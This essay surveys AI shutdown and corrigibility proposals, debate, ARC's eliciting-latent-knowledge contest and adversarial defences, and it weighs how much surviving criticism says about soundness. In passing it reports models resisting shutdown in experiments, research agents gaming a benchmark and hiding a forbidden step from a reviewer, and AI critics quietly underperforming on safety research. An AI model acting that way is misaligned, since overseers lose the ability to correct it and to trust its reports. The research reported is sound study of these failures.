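A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If it is too small, the agent will go to some trouble to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that somebody presses it. Utility indifference instead adds compensation to the agent's shutdown score:

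compensation = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will shut down when told to, and that it won't give up any of its normal score to change the chance of being told to.

They also proved that it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for cranes. If it includes a feature that makes the cranes obey the shutdown button, it expects a normal score of 100 and a shutdown score of 0. Leaving the feature out saves a little work, which raises the normal score to 101, but the cranes would keep moving after a shutdown, so the shutdown score falls to −1,000. The compensation then rises from 100 to 1,101. The agent now expects 101 whether or not the button is pressed, compared with 100 if it includes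 the feature, so it leaves the feature out.

In the other failure, the agent arranges for its own shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score when the button is not pressed is 10, and the compensation raises the expected score when it is pressed to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

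MIRI's *New paper* (October 2014) announced these results about four years after Armstrong's proposal. But Armstrong had warned in 2010 that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference, so part of the objection was known from the start.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but that the crane problem was close to the core of the method. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) still named the fourth requirement as the one the 2015 designs provably failed to meet. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proved that indifference works under certain conditions. One condition is that people can still shut down everything the agent has built, which excludes the crane problem by assumption. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), published fifteen years after Armstrong's paper, presents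 a method that meets the other four requirements, with an extension for the fourth.

### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent that would have an incentive to keep it.

In a game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 8, because she switches the robot off when the action would harm her. They proved that if the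 person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

They also showed that the incentive can disappear when people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 5, and the robot does better by acting without asking. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

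Ten months later, Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, attacked the assumption about the robot instead. In Carey's version, there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the robot's reward function. A robot with this error is sure that a certain action is good, whatever the person turns out to want. It expects to learn nothing from her command to shut down, so it ignores the command. In half of these cases she loses 50 points, which is an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, in a game where she can win at most 2. She would be better off without the robot, whatever instructions she gave it.

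Carey then tried some repairs. Programmers can hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, but it may then avoid giving the person a chance to press the button. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference. The robot left the button alone if avoiding it meant a tiny loss, but avoided it if that brought a tiny gain, for example from reusing the button's parts.

The 2016 theorem still holds under its assumption that the robot reasons correctly about what the person wants. But Carey argued that a shutdown button is for cases where something has gone wrong, including in the code that is supposed to make the robot respect the button. That seems to me a decisive objection to relying on the theorem.

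Later papers have extended the game without removing this difficulty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the robot and the person have different information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of goals guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game. The proof assumes the agent already has those goals, so somebody still has to build them in without a sign error.

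### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One system gives an answer and another attacks it. They argue about the weakest step, then about the weakest part of that step, until they reach something simple enough for a human judge to check. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, making honesty the winning strategy.

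The judge in a debate trusts an answer because a capable opponent attacked it and failed, which is much the same reason that a bank trusts AES encryption. Debate therefore depends on how likely the opponent is to find a flaw, and this is where problems appeared.

In December 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many steps so that only one is wrong and neither side can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits Barnes with an example about prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but to say which range contains a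 factor she would have to find one, which may be infeasible.

In the 2025 repair, the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to name the false one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the opponent knows that one is false but not which. She can give each step a 0.1% chance of being false. If these chances are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all the steps are true, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The actual protocol is more complicated, and the proof that the honest side wins assumes that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the answer. The repair came four and a half years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem.

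### Incomplete preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley entered an alignment contest with a proposal to give AI agents no preference between any two futures in which they shut down at different times. Such an agent could prefer earning $3 to earning $2 before a shutdown on Tuesday, but it would have no preference between earning $3 before a shutdown on Tuesday and $300 before one on Friday. It wouldn't be exactly indifferent, because making one option slightly better wouldn't lead it to prefer that option. Similarly, a hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, even after someone adds a handful of hay. Preventing a shutdown usually uses resources, so the agent should have a reason not to try.

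John Wentworth and David Lorell objected within months, in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagined two friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. One likes anchovy least and vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy. The other likes it most and vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Both can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, with probabilities that make the deal fair. The pair then acts as if it had a complete ranking. An agent with gaps in its preferences has a similar reason to fill them, and filling them may bring back the incentive to avoid shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell called their argument intuitive and said they hoped somebody else would make it rigorous.

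Sami Petersen replied the same year in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule for choosing between plans. The agent rejects any plan that is worse than another available one, remembers which plans it passed over earlier, and otherwise picks freely. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses without filling all the gaps in its preferences. A critic could still worry that the agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then defend that plan. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* lists the tendency of incomplete preferences to become complete as one of the main difficulties.

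By 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, had trained small agents this way in simple grid games. The agents collected coins efficiently and chose almost at random between shorter and longer games. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objected that choosing almost at random makes the agents much less useful. In one example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, but the trained agent presses it only about half the time. It would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins, so there is no limit to how much it can lose.

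Cullen and colleagues knew about this drawback. Thorstad's objection does not affect the claim about shutdown, but it weakens the claim that the agent would otherwise pursue its goals well.

### How the four proposals fared

| Proposal | Published | First serious objection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 2010 | The agent may build machines that ignore shutdown | about 4 years |
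| Off-switch game | November 2016 | A programming error can remove the incentive to obey | 10 months |
| Debate | May 2018 | A false argument may have no step that anyone can refute | 2 years 7 months |
| Incomplete preferences | 2023 | The agent may fill the gaps in its preferences | months |

All four proposals drew a serious objection within about four years, but only the objection to utility indifference is clearly a break. It refutes the claim that indifference meets all five requirements, but not Armstrong's narrower theorem. Barnes and Christiano's objection comes close to breaking the original hope for debate. Carey attacked an assumption, and people still disagree about whether Wentworth and Lorell were right.

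To their credit, Armstrong and Christiano each helped write the main objection to his own proposal. This shows that designers can find flaws in their own work if they keep looking for years, but it also suggests that hardly anyone else was looking.

### Builders and breakers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, made attacking proposals part of how it works. One researcher plays the builder and proposes a way to train an AI system. Another plays the breaker and describes a plausible outcome of the training in which the method fails. The builder then revises the proposal or starts again. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, because ARC wanted methods that would work even in the worst case.

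ARC applied this method to a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and tapes a photograph of it over the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while its owners see nothing wrong. The owners want to train the AI to tell them what it knows, but they can check its answers only when they can see for themselves what happened. In those cases, an AI that says what the owners would believe gives the same answers as one that tells the truth.

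In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes of up to $50,000 for new training strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, giving 32 proposals $5,000 to $20,000 each and another 24 $1,000 each. None of the proposals solved the problem. A prize mostly meant that a proposal had overcome the counterexamples ARC had already published, and ARC could award one even if it then found a new counterexample.

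By the rule of three, zero solutions in 197 attempts would be surprising if more than about 1.5% of such proposals were sound. But many entries used similar ideas, so they weren't 197 independent attempts, and ARC's standard could have rejected a method that would work in practice. The contest is better evidence that the problem is hard than of how many alignment proposals are flawed.

The contest also paid people mainly for building proposals. ARC's small staff did most of the judging, so if an entry had survived, it would have been tested mainly by a few people with the same view of the problem, working for a few weeks.

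### Who attacks alignment proposals

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Most of the technical researchers test or train existing models. My rough guess is that one in twenty of them, or 30 people, could properly check a formal proposal about shutdown, and most of those 30 are presumably busy with their own projects. That number is similar to Katz's guess that fewer than fifty people understood both fields behind the attack on SIKE.

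Even 30 may be too high, because the same people keep appearing in the history of the four proposals. Carey wrote the 2017 objection with funding from MIRI, which had posed the original problem, and later co-wrote *Human Control*. Wentworth credits the idea behind *Why Not Subagents?* to Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*. Petersen replied to Wentworth in defence of Thornley, and thanks both of them for discussing the reply. People who talk to each other this much can criticise a proposal quickly and expertly, but their failures to find a flaw are far from independent.

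Most of this work also assumes that an AI system is an agent that maximises a score or has well-defined preferences. A system trained on human text may not fit that description well, and if it doesn't, a correct proof about such agents could tell us little about it. Thorstad disputes another common assumption, that it is hard to build a competent AI that would accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe. He compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on the pavement but drops it when told to. If he's right, people have spent years attacking and repairing solutions to a problem that may be easier than they thought.

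Incentives shrink the pool further. Journals may publish new proposals, and ARC paid for them, but critics get little reward for carefully refuting someone else's forum post, and even less for finding no flaw. Authors can also dispute whether an objection breaks their proposal.

### Defences against adversarial examples

Machine-learning researchers have a better record of broken proposals in a neighbouring field. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with a change so small that people hardly notice it, but which makes a model misclassify the input. Many researchers have published defences, and a few others have gone back to test them in batches:

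| Re-evaluation | Defences tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them only partly |
| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 |

In all, 30 of the 32 defences (94%) failed. The designers had tested their defences before publishing them, and those in the 2020 group had mostly tried attacks tailored to their own designs. This is another example of Schneier's law. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar result for a dozen newer defences for language models.

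The 94% is a biased estimate of the base rate because the testers didn't pick defences at random. Nicholas Carlini also took part in all three re-evaluations, so the results partly reflect the skill of one very good attacker. The two defences that held up in 2018 both trained the model on adversarial examples, a simple approach that has lasted fairly well.

An alignment proposal could be more or less likely to fail than these defences. Alignment proposals usually make broader claims, because they cover systems that don't exist yet, but some come with a theorem, which most of the defences lacked. I would use 6% as a middle estimate of the chance that a new alignment proposal is sound, though anything from 2% to 20% is defensible.

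### The dispute over security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and co-wrote *Corrigibility*, thinks that surviving attacks counts for little without a positive argument that the design is safe. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he contrasts two ways to protect users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines a thief stealing the password file, so she encrypts it. An engineer with what he calls security mindset stores only a scrambled form of each password, which can be used to check a login but can't easily be turned back into the password. The second design is better because it relies on fewer assumptions, whether or not anyone has attacked either.

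Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the computer security mindset suits AI badly. He said that a computer program may crash if one bit changes, but a neural network usually keeps working after losing a few connections or doubling in size. Training also doesn't search for flaws the way an attacker does. He added that people in computer security normally expect a demonstration of a supposed break, while alignment researchers often accept a break that someone has only imagined.

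Yudkowsky's side answers the point about enemies by arguing that training doesn't try to outwit anyone but may produce a system that does, so researchers have to think about that system before they train it.

The history of ciphers and proofs mostly supports Yudkowsky's view of unbroken designs. SIKE had a long record of surviving attacks but no strong argument that its extra points were harmless. AES also had a long record, but its designers could show that the strongest known kind of attack would fail after a few rounds. A positive argument isn't enough either, since OCB2's security proof contained a mistake. But an argument gives critics something specific to check, and it can rule out whole families of attacks that nobody has tried.

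Pope's demand for demonstrations is also useful when people can run the experiment. Some alignment researchers feared that part of a model might learn to steer training to preserve itself. Somebody built a toy example in which this happened, but the effect faded in a more realistic version with more dimensions. So an imagined failure can be possible in principle but still a poor guide to what training usually produces.

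Researchers had predicted for years that AI systems would resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models by warning them, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. As Thorstad recounts, the three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. The prediction came true in some form, but much of the resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions, and it took experiments to learn both.

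A proof is enough to establish a mathematical claim, so nobody needs to build the agent with the coin and the little arm to know that utility indifference fails the third requirement. Pope's objection applies when a critic tells a story about how training might go wrong. Suppose critics can think of such a story for 95% of flawed proposals and 80% of sound ones. If we gave a proposal a 20% chance of being sound, hearing a story should lower that only to about 17%. If critics try hard and can't think of one, the chance should rise to 50%, because they so rarely fail to find a story when a proposal is flawed.

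I think Yudkowsky is right that surviving every attack so far shows little by itself, and Pope is right that an imagined failure of a training method is weak evidence until somebody tests it. But for some failures, the first convincing test might be the disaster itself, so a good argument may be the only evidence available in time.

### AI systems as critics

A field with so few critics could try using AI systems instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten known faults, such as deception or flattery, in a small language model. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw how each one scored. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, and also improved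 results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' methods outperformed the best human ideas after about six hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the agents could test and improve their methods and the researchers could not, so the comparison doesn't show who had better first ideas.

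The agents were building repairs, and a benchmark checked whether they worked. Chen and colleagues chose these ten faults partly because checking a repair doesn't require human judgement. No benchmark scores criticism of Thornley's proposal, so if an AI critic reports that it found nothing wrong with the argument, someone has to judge how well it searched.

The agents also cheated in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewing program. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they detected, but any they missed would have inflated the results.

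AI agents that can easily produce proposals may even leave surviving proposals less tested. The agents proposed more than 1,600 methods for the ten faults, far more than people could examine closely. If AI produces proposals faster than people or machines can seriously attack them, most unbroken proposals will be ones that nobody has attacked.

An AI critic might also do less than its best without saying so. At first, Claude hardly tried on AES because it thought the attempt was hopeless, and another model might hold back because it had ethical doubts about the research.

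Suppose a model that would find 40% of flaws with full effort finds only 25% when it holds back. The Bayes factor from a failed attack then falls from 1.67 to 1.33. An open refusal would do less damage, because people would know that no attack had taken place, whereas a half-hearted search is recorded as a failed attack.

To test whether a model misses more flaws in safety research, researchers could give it the same flawed arguments under two descriptions, once as safety research and once as ordinary mathematics. If it finds fewer flaws under the first description, they should use that lower detection rate to decide how much weight to give its report that a real proposal looks sound. This wouldn't catch a model that recognises the test.

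### A calculation for incomplete preferences

Thornley's proposal is a good one to try the blind-spot formula on, because it has a clear central claim and no accepted break. Take the claim to be that a highly capable agent trained this way won't pay to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Nobody has measured any of the formula's four inputs for alignment proposals, so each gets a range:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chance of soundness if only this input varies |
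|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 6% | 20% | 4% to 33% |
| Serious independent attacks | 5 | 10 | 30 | 9% to 14% |
| Detection probability per attack | 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% to 13% |
| Share of flawed proposals with an invisible flaw | 20% | 40% | 70% | 15% to 8% |

The starting range comes from the adversarial defences, widened in both directions. Five attacks is roughly the number of detailed published criticisms and replies, and 30 would mean that everyone in the estimated pool had tried. The detection probabilities are guesses at how likely an expert is to find a flaw after a week or two on the proposal. The last range is wide because some flaws might appear only in systems far more capable than those in Cullen and colleagues' grid games, and nobody can plant such a flaw to see who finds it.

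With the middle values, the Bayes factor is about 1.9, and surviving criticism raises the chance that the claim is true from 6% to 11%. With the least favourable value for every input, the chance stays close to 2%, and with the most favourable values, it rises from 20% to 56%.

These figures count every objection so far as a failed attack, which favors the proposal. If there is a 25% chance that Wentworth and Lorell's objection breaks it, the middle estimate falls from 11% to about 8%.

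The starting probability affects the estimate most. With the other middle values unchanged, even an unlimited number of failed attacks by the same people would raise the estimate only to 14%. Training much more capable agents with the proposed method, and giving them an easy and tempting chance to avoid shutdown, could reveal flaws that nobody can find by reading the argument.
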